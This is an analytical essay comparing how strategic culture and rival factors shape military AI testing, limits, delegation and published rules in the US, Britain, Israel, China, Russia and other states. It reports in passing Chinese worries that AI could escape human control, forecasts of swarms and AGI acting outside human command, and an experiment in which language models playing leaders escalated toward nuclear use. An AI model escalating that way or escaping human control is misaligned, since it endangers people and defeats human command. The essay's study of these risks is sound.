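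The first of those newspaper articles also describes the American approach as top-down, whereas Adamsky says that American innovation usually comes from the bottom up. Both can be right, because the Pentagon looks hierarchical next to an Israeli engineer delivering a new device to the front by car, and loose next to the Soviet General Staff. Adamsky says that a culture's position on these scales is relative, and many claims about national styles are meaningless without a stated comparison.

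An entry with an asterisk cannot support the cultural account, because it fits any outcome. All five entries under delegation have an asterisk, so Adamsky's version of culture helps least with the question that worries people most, how much armies will let machines decide. Its clearest predictions are about how states write their rules.

### What the five rivals predict

External threat, regime type, industrial capacity, bureaucratic interest and imitation could each produce differences, or similarities, that look cultural.

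| Rival explanation | Testing | Limits | Delegation | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External threat | Gets shorter as war approaches | Loosen in war and tighten in peace | Grows where attacks are fast or communications fail | Rises as units come to depend on a system |
| Regime type | More independent and public in democracies | Courts and legislatures can enforce them in democracies | Unclear, since autocrats may fear both disloyal officers and machines they cannot check | Public distrust restrains democracies more |
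| Industrial capacity | Grows with the supply of engineers, data and test ranges | Strictest on weapons the state cannot yet build | Follows the arrival of equipment that works | Follows reliability |
| Bureaucratic interest | Light for a service's favourite project and heavy for a competitor's | Protect existing jobs and units | Slow where it would make a command unnecessary | Varies by service, in similar ways across countries |
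| Imitation | Converges on the methods of a leading military | Converge in wording | Spreads after a visible success | Spreads after a visible success |

The threat and culture explanations differ most clearly in what they predict over time. If Israel tests briefly because Israelis like to improvise, a habit that took generations to form, it should do so in quiet years too, whereas if the pressure of enemy attack is the cause, testing should lengthen after a ceasefire. The complaint in The Jerusalem Post that bureaucratic barriers fall in wartime and return afterwards supports the threat explanation, though one opinion piece is weak evidence. Adamsky's own brief on the country, *The Israeli Approach to Defense Innovation*, gives structural reasons for Israel's fixation on military technology before social ones.

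In this group of countries, regime type is the hardest rival explanation to separate from culture, because the three democracies are also the three countries that Adamsky's approach would expect to differ from Russia and China. If American and British rules proved more detailed than Chinese ones, both explanations would fit. Differences among the democracies are more informative. If Israel's written limits turned out much looser than Britain's, regime type could not explain the difference, but Israel's greater exposure to attack might.

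Industrial capacity can change faster than culture, as it has in China. NDU Press (2020) reports that China had almost no modern-generation military systems before 2000, yet by 2018 the vice chairman of the US Joint Chiefs was warning that it could equal American military technology by 2020. If capacity governs testing, Chinese testing should have expanded with Chinese industry, whereas if culture governs it, China's way of testing should have stayed recognisable even as the amount grew. The American case is harder to interpret, because Adamsky partly explains the national reliance on machines and firepower by nearly two centuries in which the United States never fought an enemy with a larger economy. If wealth created the culture, it may be a mistake to treat capacity and culture as rival explanations.

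If bureaucratic interest is the explanation, the services should differ from one another. Adamsky provides some evidence for this, finding that American innovation came mostly from the individual services, which had published their own professional journals for decades before the Joint Chiefs founded one in 1993. Adamsky also finds the US Air Force and Navy keener on technology than the Army and Marines. Organisational culture could explain that, but so could the fact that pilots and sailors cannot do their jobs without expensive machines. Comparing services across countries could help distinguish the effects of national culture from those of service interest. If the Russian air force resembled the American air force more than it resembled the Russian army, that would count against national culture as the explanation.

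If militaries imitate one another, national differences should be short-lived. Matthew Tattar, a professor at the US Naval War College, argues that militaries copy and counter new technology so quickly that being first soon brings little advantage (reported in The Signal, 2025). By 2025 both Russia and Ukraine had drones in the field. But equipment is easier to copy than a testing organisation, and militaries may imitate selectively. Adamsky says that the Soviet army readily borrowed foreign ideas while Americans preferred their own, so culture may influence who copies whom. The Soviet features of the US doctrine AirLand Battle are a fairly large exception to the claim about Americans.

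These explanations can all be partly true. The threats a country faces might determine when it fields a system, its capacity might determine what it can field, and its culture might determine how it writes the rules.

### How much a successful prediction should count

Bayes' rule gives a way of working out how far a piece of evidence should change one's mind. Suppose an analyst considers a cultural explanation and one rival equally likely at first, so each has a prior probability of 0.5. Culture gives some observation, such as a detailed set of rules, a probability of 0.8. The rival gives it 0.7. (All the probabilities in this example and the ones after it are invented.) Once the analyst has made the observation, the probability of the cultural explanation is

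(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.40 / 0.75 ≈ 0.53.

The cultural explanation predicted the observation correctly, and its probability rose by three percentage points. If the probability of the observation under the rival explanation had been only 0.2, the same calculation would have raised the cultural explanation's probability to 0.40 / 0.50, or 0.80.

An observation that separates the explanations well also puts the cultural explanation at greater risk. If the detailed rules fail to appear, the probability of the cultural explanation falls to 0.40 in the first case and to 0.20 in the second. An advocate of strategic culture who looks only for the first kind of evidence will rarely find strong evidence against the theory and will learn very little about whether it is right.

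Weak evidence can add up. Ten independent observations like the first one would raise the probability of the cultural explanation to about 0.79. But government documents are seldom independent. If ten Pentagon papers repeat a phrase from one directive, they count as something closer to one observation, and the probability should stay near 0.53.

The calculation also assumes that exactly one of the two explanations is true, which is too simple for the reasons above. Nobody can estimate these probabilities precisely. Even a rough estimate is useful, though, because making one requires the analyst to consider how likely the evidence would have been if the cultural explanation were wrong.

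### Reading policies and silence

Declared policy is poor evidence of practice, as Israel's experience shows. In 1982 the Israeli air force fought in a way that no Israeli doctrine yet described, so a foreign analyst who relied on official texts would have missed a real innovation. In April 2006, a few months before a war in Lebanon, the chief of the General Staff approved a new concept of operations. According to Adamsky's account, many senior officers had used its vocabulary without studying it, some were embarrassed to admit that they did not understand it, and units applied it only partially during the fighting. An analyst who relied on official texts then would have wrongly credited Israel with an innovation.

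Claims about Russia call for similar caution. *Book Review Roundtable*, a discussion of Adamsky's later work on Russian deterrence, includes one contributor's observation that Russians have historically been better at developing theory than at carrying it out. The contributor also warns that Western analysts can become enamoured of foreign concepts when they have little information about practice. This warning also applies to Russian and Chinese writing on AI, because an article about a future weapon is much better evidence of what its author thinks than of what any unit has tested.

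Secrecy can lead to the opposite error, in which an analyst finds no published test of a system and concludes that nobody tested it. The lack of a published test is stronger evidence in a country that usually publishes its tests. Suppose the analyst starts with even odds that testing took place. In an open country where only 20% of tested systems leave no public trace, finding no trace raises the probability that the system was not tested from 0.5 to 1 / (1 + 0.2), or about 0.83. In a country where 90% of tested systems leave no trace, it raises the probability only to 1 / (1 + 0.9), or about 0.53.

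Unequal publication can therefore make countries appear to differ culturally when they don't. If two countries each ran 50 test campaigns, and one published 20 and the other only one, a researcher counting reports would conclude that the first tested twenty times as much. The bias can also work against the more open country. Its auditors and journalists publicise failed trials, so its weapons may seem less reliable than those of a state that releases only parade footage. Comparisons between the United States, Britain and Israel are less affected than comparisons of any of them with China or Russia, though all three still keep a lot secret.

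## Command traditions and the decisions given to machines

Adamsky's national traits did not clearly predict how far any of the five countries would delegate decisions to machines. Command traditions are more directly relevant because they govern how much a general lets a captain decide. Under centralised command, superiors keep detailed control over how subordinates carry out orders, while under mission command they set the aim and let subordinates choose how to reach it. Each tradition gives reasons to expect an army to allow machines as much freedom to decide as it allows its captains, and also reasons to expect the opposite.

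### Obedience and judgement

A commander who wants to control every move has good reason to dislike a machine that acts out of sight. A drone beyond radio range, for example, cannot report what it is doing or receive corrections. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, lists a lack of delegated authority and a lack of individual initiative at tactical levels among the Russian military's weaknesses. Officers trained in such a system get little practice writing the kind of instructions an autonomous weapon needs, which must be applied without further guidance.

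The same commander might prefer machines because they obey, whereas soldiers can refuse to fire, desert or join a coup. *Autonomous weapons and incentives for oppression* (2016), an essay on the international politics blog Duck of Minerva, considers riot-control robots with remote human operators. The operators could be fewer than the riot police they replaced, and digital records would make them easier to supervise. They could also work in a handful of buildings, where a few armed loyalists could watch them. In the long run, more general AI might replace security forces altogether and protect an authoritarian government from challenge. The essay is speculative and concerns crowds rather than battles, but a ruler who distrusts the army would have the same motive to prefer machines.

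Mission command seems well suited to directing machines. An order such as "hold this crossing until dusk" leaves the method open, whether it goes to a captain or a machine. *Autonomy on the Battlefield*, a commentary on military drones, divides command into authority, responsibility and decision-making, and argues that a commander can give a machine control of a task and remain the commander.

Mission command depends on trust in human judgement. A captain ordered to defend a river crossing can work out that, if the enemy has already crossed somewhere else, the crossing no longer matters and the colonel would now want the troops elsewhere. A machine with the same order may go on defending the crossing. The captain can also answer for the choice afterwards. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), a chapter from the US defence institute DKI APCSS, argues that AI speeds up a long trend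 of distancing those who use force from those who suffer it, but does not change the moral structure of war. If so, a commander who delegates a decision to a machine keeps all of the responsibility that would have been shared with a captain.

Contrary to the natural expectation, a centralised army could delegate more to machines than an army that practises mission command. In an invented example, a captain and a machine each face 100 situations under the same plan. The captain departs from the plan in 20 of them, improving the result 15 times and worsening it 5 times. The machine never departs from the plan on purpose, but it misreads the situation 10 times, always with a bad result. A general in the centralised army, who treats any departure as a failure, counts 20 failures by the captain and 10 by the machine, and so prefers the machine. A general in the army that practises mission command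 looks only at results and prefers the captain.

The answer could change again if the general in a centralised army worries more about errors nobody can explain than about disobedient officers. To predict what such an army will do, an analyst therefore also has to know whether its leaders fear disloyal subordinates more than losing track of events.

### Two centralised traditions

China and Russia are useful to compare because both have centralised militaries, inherited their military theory from Marxism, and measure themselves against the United States. *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?* (Puranen and Kukkola, 2025) examines what each country's military writers expect of AI, using texts from January 2014 to October 2024. The Russian texts came mainly from military journals, with some foreign-policy journals, official documents and news articles. The Chinese texts included books,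 academic articles and commentary from military magazines and newspapers. Puranen and Kukkola coded references to AI, grouped them into themes, and condensed the themes into "core assumptions", the shared beliefs on which a country's picture of war depends.

They found seven such assumptions in Russia and six in China. The table pairs those that roughly correspond.

| Russian assumption | Chinese assumption |
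|---|---|
| AI will make command systems able to learn and adapt | AI will transform the networks that link sensors, commanders and weapons |
| Robots will fill the battlefield | Unmanned and autonomous weapons will do more and more of the fighting |
| Information superiority decides wars | Wars will turn on which side thinks faster and better disrupts the other's thinking |
| AI changes the quality of military power | AI changes the nature of military power and could let China overtake the United States |
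| AI offers large effects for a small investment | |
| AI affects nuclear deterrence and strategic stability | |
| A great power must control its own information technology | |
| | Shifting groups of people and machines will replace traditional units |
| | Economic, cyber and psychological attacks will blur the line between war and peace |

Russian and Chinese writers differ most clearly over command. Russian authors give AI a supporting role and do not usually endorse merging human and machine decision-making. Chinese authors expect commanders and AI to form a "hybrid intelligence" that runs operations together. In one Chinese description, the commander would define only broad objectives, and the system would produce a choice of plans for the commander to develop. This is close to mission command with software in the subordinate's place, although the Chinese military gives its human subordinates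 far less freedom.

Some Chinese forecasts go further. In a 2021 book that Puranen and Kukkola discuss, Hu and Sun expect AI to handle routine tasks such as intelligence analysis until about 2030, and small swarms to fight increasingly outside human control around the 2050s. In a final, undated phase, artificial general intelligence would command whole formations and decide for itself how to conduct operations.

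If centralised command determined how militaries think about machines, the Russian and Chinese writers should have agreed on this point. Suppose a shared command tradition would make such a disagreement 20% likely, and the rival explanations would make it 60% likely. An analyst who began with even odds on the tradition should then give it only a one in four chance. (These figures are invented, but it is hard to think of plausible ones that would help the theory.)

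A defender of the theory could replace "centralised" with a more specific description. Russian authors inherited decades of Soviet work on automated control, so they may see AI as the next version of a familiar tool. Puranen and Kukkola suggest something similar to explain Russia's interest in AI for procurement and planning. The explanation is plausible, but it needs testing against evidence other than the disagreement it was designed to explain.

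Other explanations have nothing to do with command. Puranen and Kukkola point to China's position as a rising power, for which a military revolution is an opportunity, whereas Russian authors more often see a threat. Industrial capacity may also be a factor. The National Bureau of Asian Research's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* says China's military benefits from a robust civilian AI industry, and a country with such an industry has more reason to imagine an army built around AI.

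The comparison may also exaggerate the disagreement. Puranen and Kukkola note that Russian writers look less far ahead. An author describing what the army should buy next will naturally give AI a smaller role than one describing the 2050s, even if both would hand the same decisions to a machine today. The study does not report how many authors hold each assumption, so a few enthusiastic writers could strongly influence the Chinese results. Puranen and Kukkola also warn that Russian military debates do not fully match how the armed forces prepare for war.

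### Russian automation before and after AI

Soviet officers were discussing the automation of command by the 1960s. Anureyev and Khabarov set out its principles in a secret lecture written in 1968, which the CIA later translated (*General Staff Academy Lectures*, 1976). They wanted automated control to raise combat readiness, make command more efficient and reduce staff officers' work. They also taught the principles of military cybernetics, the study of control and feedback applied to armed forces.

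Marshal Matvey Zakharov, then chief of the General Staff, argued in 1970 that scientific methods of controlling troops were inconceivable without computers. He described three stages, in which the armed forces would first install computers and punch-card calculators, then automate separate areas of work, and finally join these into systems covering many levels of command (Zakharov 1975, CIA translation).

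Officers disagreed about how far down the automation should go. One author proposed limiting it to armies and fronts (a front is a group of armies), using civilian computers and existing communication lines. The reply, translated by the CIA (1976), defended the established view that the forces should be automated at every level, using purpose-built military equipment. It argued that only such a system could close the gap between modern weapons and the outdated means of controlling them. Automating every level would also have given senior commanders a much closer view of their juniors, which suits a centralised army.

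Puranen and Kukkola explain that even the most advanced Russian automated control systems were expert systems, which do not learn but follow rules that people wrote in advance. A general who approves the rules has in effect already made the decision, and the machine only applies it more widely and quickly. A system that learns from data, however, can respond in ways that nobody approved. Vasily Burenok, a leading Russian theorist of military AI, defines AI by its intuition, adaptability and self-learning. A military with the Soviet view of automation might therefore accept a great deal of rule-based automation while keeping learned systems in an advisory role.

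Much current Russian writing fits that expectation. Some authors treat AI as a coefficient in the "correlation of forces", the Soviet method of calculating two sides' relative strength, and estimate that it could make weapons five to fifteen times as effective. Used this way, AI would strengthen an army without changing its command structure. But others say AI can make decisions from incomplete information in rapidly changing situations, which is most of what a commander does.

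The cautious majority may not be distinctively Russian either. CNAS (2024) found that Russia's defence ministry envisions AI as an aid to operators and commanders, and that Russian thinking about AI development is consistent with that of other major powers. McDermott and Bartles (2020), in *The Russian Military Decision-Making Process & Automated Command and Control*, start from the opposite premise, that Russia's armed forces have their own military culture, especially in how they make decisions. Both may be right, since two armies can give software the same advisory role within very different staff procedures.

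The war in Ukraine has severely strained the Soviet idea of a single system from top to bottom. In 2019 the Jamestown Foundation's *Moscow Showcases Breakthrough in Automated Command and Control* reported an announcement by Russia's defence ministry and concluded that Russian automated command had moved beyond anything NATO possessed. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, written after years of fighting, finds instead that combat exposed the limits of centralised modernisation and that the effort shifted to tactical software such as Svod, which gives units a picture of the battlefield. Civilian engineers and volunteers built many of the tools that connect drones with artillery. The pressure of war therefore seems to have affected what Russian units use more than the inherited preference for central integration did.

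Russian writing on the safety of military AI has grown since the early 2020s. In April 2021 Denis Galkin and Andrei Stepanov published an article in *Military Thought*, the General Staff's journal, on *bezopasnost* in the use of military AI. The word means both safety and security, so the subject covers accidental failures as well as enemy interference. Puranen and Kukkola cite the article among works that point out ethical and legal risks, predict that autonomous combat robots are another 10 to 15 years away, and reject the idea of "terminator" androids. They also cite it on how AI could upset strategic stability.

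According to the NATO Defense College, the same issue carried an article by Burenok on AI's role in future military confrontation. In a separate article, *Problems of Using Artificial Intelligence Systems in Military Affairs* (2021), Burenok identifies eight problems in complying with humanitarian law when developing and using such systems. *AI and Autonomy in Russia* (2022), a digest from the American research organisation CNA, includes a Russian article on the legal regulation of military AI.

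These works are good evidence that Russian military journals publish doubts about AI, but weaker evidence for the influence of centralised command. An engineer worried about unreliable software and a lawyer worried about civilian deaths would both recommend human supervision, whatever their army's command tradition.

### China's distrusted officers

The Chinese Communist Party controls the People's Liberation Army (PLA) directly, and political commissars share power with operational commanders. Larry Wortzel, a former US military attaché in Beijing, argues that this arrangement leaves China without an effective command structure and that AI weapons will make the problem worse (Washington Times, 2025). A system that proposes an attack within seconds is of limited use if two officers must agree before anyone acts on it. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, suggests in *China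 Bets Big on Military AI* that centralised decision-making may hinder the PLA's use of AI decision support.

Distrust of officers could have the opposite effect. In *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), an article for *Foreign Affairs*, Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul argue that China's leaders do not trust the PLA's chain of command and may use AI as an alternative to a weak, inexperienced officer corps. They base this partly on thousands of PLA procurement requests, many of them for tools that assist decisions. The requests are weak evidence of distrust, because the article describes American projects with similar purposes, and a military that fully trusted its officers would still want them to decide faster. The article's comparison of the two countries is also uneven, because it sets a US rule requiring human judgement against the PLA's possible temptation to do without it.

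China's declared position is much like the American one. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 articles from *PLA Daily*, the official newspaper of the Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces. Roughly 57,000 of them concerned AI, command or Party control, and the number of these that explicitly reserved final authority for a human commander rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. The reason the newspaper usually gives is that only a human can bear the risks and responsibility of war.

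The increase partly reflects wider coverage of AI, which grew from 967 articles to 2,513. The share of these articles that insisted on human authority rose only from about 4.7% to 6.1%. Articles linking AI to command roughly tripled, which accounts for most of the increase. The figures suggest that the newspaper has not dropped the principle as its interest in AI has grown. Because Lim counted keywords and phrases, the figures measure how often the newspaper uses certain language, not what individual officers believe.

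Lim found that operational language was more than 20 times as common as the language of Party control. That counts against the simplest version of the cultural argument, in which fear of losing Party control explains this insistence on human commanders. However, Lim warns that in the PLA an argument about professional responsibility can also serve a political purpose.

*PLA Daily* also publishes more ambitious ideas. *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (Takagi, 2025) reviewed about 370 of the newspaper's 2023 articles on military theory, of which 132 discussed military AI and 40 dealt with its use in decision-making. Some writers expected AI to develop in three phases. It would first improve human decisions, for instance by finding historical parallels to a planned battle. It would then generate whole operational plans from a commander's guidance, and eventually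 dominate decisions throughout the fighting. Other writers insisted that humans would rule the battlefield for the foreseeable future.

This variety helps reconcile Lim's results with those of Puranen and Kukkola. "Hybrid intelligence" mostly describes how commanders and software will produce a plan, while the newspaper's insistence on human authority concerns who approves it. A commander who can only choose among plans written by software may formally make the decision but still have delegated much of the judgement.

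Chinese experts have openly doubted whether AI is ready for such a role. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) examines 59 journal articles from 2020 to 2022 that discussed obstacles to military AI. PLA affiliates wrote 20 of them, and engineers or researchers in the defence industry wrote 16. Many of the writers worried that people could not understand how AI reached its recommendations, that it might escape control, and that it would fail when conditions changed. They feared escalation, civilian deaths and attacks on friendly forces, and also mentioned automation bias.

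Several doubts concerned data. China had not fought a war for more than four decades, and its exercises lacked the scale and intensity of combat. Some military records existed only on paper. The articles predate the rapid advances in AI since 2022, so their remarks about what AI cannot do are outdated. Better software does not make up for the missing combat records, however. Censorship may have removed some criticism from the sample, but Bresnick also counted recommendations for future work as signs of present weakness, which could overstate the writers' concern.

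Western engineers have similar doubts, and Chinese culture is not needed to explain them. Lim describes a problem more closely tied to how China is governed. On 24 January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, the last two senior leaders of the Chinese military with substantial operational experience. Five of the six people Xi Jinping had appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022 were now gone. Officers who have watched their superiors disappear have a strong incentive to report that their units are ready for war, whether or not they are.

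If those reports feed a decision-support system, its advice will contain the same falsehoods. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing’s War Strategy* (2025) also describes subordinates who filter intelligence to match the leadership's views. Lim limits the argument to systems that rely on human reports, such as those for logistics, personnel and readiness. A system that tracks submarines from sensor data is much less exposed to false reporting.

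Lim found about 340 *PLA Daily* articles that linked AI to the quality or management of data, and growing attention in the newspaper to fabricated reports, but no article that connected political pressure on officers with the data that military AI depends on. The editors may not see the connection, or may be unable to print it. Either way, the connection undermines the idea that a leader who distrusts officers can avoid depending on them by using obedient software, because the software still relies on what they report.

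### Mission command and the machine subordinate

The US, British and Israeli armies all endorse mission command, though none practises it as fully as its doctrine prescribes. Eitan Shamir's *Transforming Command* (2011) traces the idea to the German army and shows how each of the three adapted it to its own habits.

The US Army's 2019 manual on mission command lists seven principles: competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. Testers can measure a machine's competence, and a commander can give it a mission order. Mutual trust is harder to apply because a machine cannot return a commander's trust, and disciplined initiative is harder still. The army credits a captain with initiative for abandoning part of a plan to achieve its purpose, but a tester would probably record a fault if a machine did the same. To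 extend mission command to machines, testers would need a way to distinguish useful departures from malfunctions before they knew the results.

The manual is about relations between people. A separate Pentagon directive covers autonomous weapons and defines them only by what they do after activation, so a weapon can meet the definition without understanding a commander's intent.

By contrast, Britain's doctrine on unmanned aircraft, published in 2011 and revised in 2017, described an autonomous system as "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". British doctrine requires almost exactly this of a subordinate under mission command. Under the definition, a machine could in principle receive a mission, but it would need an understanding of intent that no weapon of the time possessed. Britain could therefore renounce autonomous weapons without giving up anything it had or was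 about to have. In 2018 a House of Lords committee criticised the definition as out of step with those of other governments.

Two allies with the same language and command philosophy thus drew the line in different places, just as writers from two centralised militaries disagreed about AI in command. Command tradition alone does not predict the result in either comparison. The British definition suggests that tradition has a more limited influence, since officers used to thinking about a commander's intent made it their standard for machines.

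Israel is harder to compare because it publishes little of its doctrine. Its army relied on junior officers' initiative long before it wrote much about mission command, which fits Adamsky's account of the country. The Israeli military has publicly described its targeting software as a tool for human analysts. That would make the software decision support, and it leaves open whether a machine could ever be given a mission.

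### Nuclear command

Nuclear weapons are a hard case because leaders want them always to work when ordered and never to work otherwise, and a failure of either kind could be catastrophic. The American political scientist Peter Feaver described this "always/never" problem in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992). Measures that reduce one risk often increase the other. Feaver distinguished assertive control, which keeps the ability to launch in the leaders' hands, from delegative control, which gives more of it to military commanders.

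Suppose, for illustration, that a launch order has to pass four independent checks, each of which passes a genuine order 95% of the time and wrongly passes a false alarm 1% of the time. A genuine order would get through all four about 81% of the time (0.95^4), and a false alarm would get through once in 100 million. With only two checks, a genuine order would get through about 90% of the time, but so would one in 10,000 false alarms. If a single fault can mislead three of the four checks at once, the four are no safer than two independent checks.

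In 1985 the Soviet Union put into service Perimeter, a system intended to ensure retaliation even if a first strike killed the country's leaders. The leadership would switch it on during a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions and it lost contact with the General Staff, a small crew of officers in a deep bunker could launch rockets that would transmit launch orders to the surviving missiles. David Hoffman writes in *The Dead Hand* (2009) that Soviet leaders considered a fully automatic version and rejected it.

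In Perimeter, machines helped establish that war had begun, but people kept the final decision. Fox News quotes the analyst Samuel Bendett's view that the system's continued existence implies a Russian preference for semi-automatic over fully automatic systems. That is reasonable, but the crew may be a weaker safeguard than it appears. Officers who have lost contact with Moscow and whose instruments indicate nuclear explosions have little independent information with which to overrule the machine.

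The United States faced the same danger and relied more on people. In the late 1950s President Eisenhower authorised certain senior commanders to use nuclear weapons in some emergencies if they could not reach the president. The contrast fits the command traditions rather well, because American leaders trusted distant officers while Soviet leaders trusted equipment and a small crew they could watch. But the United States also built rockets that could broadcast launch orders. The two decisions were also a quarter of a century apart, and by the 1980s Soviet leaders feared American missiles that could arrive within minutes, so threat and technology may explain much of the difference.

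Recent Russian statements also leave the final decision on nuclear use to humans. *Waltzing into uncertainty* (Zatsepina, 2026) quotes experts from a defence ministry research centre who in 2021 called for AI to analyse the military and political situation for decisions on nuclear use, with officials keeping the final say. The Russian International Affairs Council describes a Russian military definition under which AI in the Strategic Missile Forces covers decision support, expert systems and intelligent weapons, chiefly missile guidance. Zatsepina notes that Russian political and military figures appear to agree that humans should retain full control, though debate continues about automating parts of early warning and nuclear command. Oleg Shakirov's survey for the European Leadership Network, *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023), draws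 largely on Russian military journals for its account of these functions.

The other recognised nuclear powers also stress human control, so culture explains little about who makes the final decision. Zatsepina argues that it matters earlier, in how each side interprets the other's actions. In Western usage, deterrence mainly means threatening to respond to an attack. The Russian term, *sderzhivanie*, is closer to "restraining" or "holding back", and it includes taking active measures before an attack. Russian doctrine also deliberately keeps opponents uncertain about when and how Russia would retaliate. Russian military science includes the idea of reflexive control, which means shaping the information opponents receive so that they choose what Russia wants.

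If Russia moved missiles during a crisis to restrain NATO, a Western system built on Western ideas of deterrence might classify the move as preparation for an attack. A Russian system might mistake a Western pause meant as reassurance for weakness. Human analysts already misread foreign doctrine in this way, but software could do it faster, and officers might find its conclusions hard to question because they appear objective.

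Zatsepina bases the argument on doctrine, speeches and earlier scholarship, and makes no claim about which AI systems Russia has put into its nuclear command. Nobody has shown that designers build a national theory of deterrence into such software, or that the theory would survive training on large amounts of international data. Zatsepina also cites a 2024 experiment in which language models playing national leaders in simulations tended to escalate, sometimes as far as using nuclear weapons. Because that tendency appeared in the models themselves, two countries that bought or copied similar models might end up with the same bias, even if their ideas of deterrence differed.

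## Published rules on human control and approval

If the national traits that Adamsky describes carry over to AI, American and British rules for it should be detailed, while Chinese and Russian rules should be general principles that leave much unsaid. This is the cultural account's clearest prediction, and it can be checked without access to secret trials because governments have published quite a lot about what they will and won't let military AI do.

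However, these texts are different kinds of document. The United States and Britain have published orders to their own defence staff, while France's fullest statement is advice from an ethics committee. China and Russia have mostly published papers for diplomats, which will be vaguer than staff orders in any culture.

### Seven countries' texts

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version, sets the American rules for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons from design to use. It does not cover cyber weapons, mines, unarmed vehicles or anything that isn't a weapon system. It therefore excludes software that only recommends targets to an analyst, however much the analyst relies on it.

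A broader American text is much weaker. In May 2021 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, issued six tenets of responsible AI for the whole Defense Department, covering governance, users' trust, the product life cycle, requirements, outside partnerships and the workforce. The tenets assign work to offices but don't create an approval that a system must pass. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that redefined "responsible AI" and called for contracts allowing any lawful use, so it is doubtful how much the tenets still matter.

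Britain's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (November 2024), covers all the AI that the defence ministry develops or uses, from office software to weapons. This includes the targeting software that the American directive leaves out. JSP 936 puts into practice five ethical principles from 2022: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. Project teams must assess ethical risks, and the most serious cases go up to ministers.

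France renounced fully autonomous lethal weapons in 2019. In April 2021 the defence ministry's ethics committee, which advises the minister but cannot give orders, explained that this did not rule out "partially autonomous" lethal weapons. It defined a fully autonomous lethal weapon as one that can change its own operating rules and attack without any human assessment of the situation, and considered such weapons unacceptable. A partially autonomous weapon may also identify and attack targets, but only after a commander has assessed the situation and set limits on time, place and conditions. The committee would accept these weapons with safeguards.

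Japan's defence ministry published guidelines in June 2025 for research and development on AI-enabled equipment. Officials first classify a project as high or low risk, depending on how the AI affects the equipment's destructive power. High-risk projects then go through a legal and policy review, followed by a technical review. A project fails the legal and policy review if it would break international law or produce a lethal weapon with no human involvement in its use.

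India's framework for *Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (October 2024) guides developers and evaluators with criteria under five principles: reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. It does not set up an approval chain for weapons.

China has published no counterpart to the American directive. In a 2018 paper for UN talks, it listed five features of the weapons that concerned it: they are lethal, act without human intervention from start to finish, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and can learn to do things their makers did not expect. In a 2021 position paper, China called for human control of weapons and for restraint, especially by major powers. In its papers for the UN talks, Russia accepts that humans should control weapons but insists that each state choose the form of control. Russia has also told other governments about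 a 2022 defence ministry concept on AI in weapons, which outsiders know mainly from such references.

| Country | Covers | Who approves | Testing | Human control | Force and exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Three senior officials, twice, for some autonomous weapons | Developmental and operational, with more after changes | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | Binds the department; the deputy secretary can waive the senior review |
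| Britain | All defence AI | Depends on risk, up to ministers | Throughout the system's life | "Context-appropriate human involvement" | Binds the ministry; no comparable waiver known |
| France | Lethal weapons with some autonomy | The ministry, with the committee's advice | Recommended | A commander assesses the situation and sets limits | Advice only |
| Japan | Research and development on equipment with AI | Ministry reviewers | Technical review of high-risk projects | Humans must have a part in the use of lethal force | Ministry guidance; no waiver known |
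| India | Military AI | No approver for weapons | Evaluation under five principles | Little that is specific to weapons | Guidance |
| China | Lethal autonomous weapons | Not public | Not public | Weapons stay under human control | Diplomatic position |
| Russia | Lethal autonomous weapons | Not public | Not public | Each state chooses the form of control | Diplomatic position |

American and British rules are detailed, while what China and Russia have published is general. This pattern fits the cultural prediction, but regime type predicts it too, and China and Russia may also have long internal rules that they keep secret.

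Japan is a better test. The anthropologist Edward Hall, who introduced the distinction between high-context and low-context cultures, treated Japan as a standard example of a high-context culture. If culture shaped Japan's rules, they should leave much unstated, but they set out a sequence of reviews with criteria for each. Japan is also a democracy and an American ally, so regime type and imitation both predict detailed rules. Suppose, for illustration, that rules this detailed were 30% likely under the cultural explanation and 70% likely under the rival explanations. An analyst who initially gave the cultural explanation a 50% chance should then lower it to 30%.

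### One weapon through the American review

The US Army could put the tank-finder from the earlier example into a munition that circles an area and dives on the tanks it finds. Under US Department of Defense definitions, whether this weapon is autonomous depends on who selects the target. It is semi-autonomous if an operator picks out a particular formation of enemy tanks and the munition homes in on those. It is autonomous if the operator tells it to attack any tank of a certain model inside a ten-kilometre square, because a model of tank is not a "specific target group". The same hardware could do either, and a weapon with both modes counts as autonomous.

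Officials then check whether the weapon is exempt from senior review. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt. Operator-supervised weapons are exempt if they target equipment and not people, and either protect bases, crewed vehicles or ships by intercepting sudden or massed attacks, or defend unmanned vehicles on operations. Jammers and similar devices that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment are also exempt. A project team that claims an exemption should document why, and a working group of Pentagon policy, legal, testing and military staff can advise on doubtful cases. The munition needs the review because it attacks tanks rather than defending anything.

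The first review comes before formal development. The request goes to the under secretary for policy, who must approve it together with the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Besides the points described earlier, such as the risk to things that are not targets, these officials verify that the munition is designed to finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended or, if it cannot, to break off or ask an operator for further input. They also need a preliminary legal review and a plan for following the department's five ethical principles for AI.

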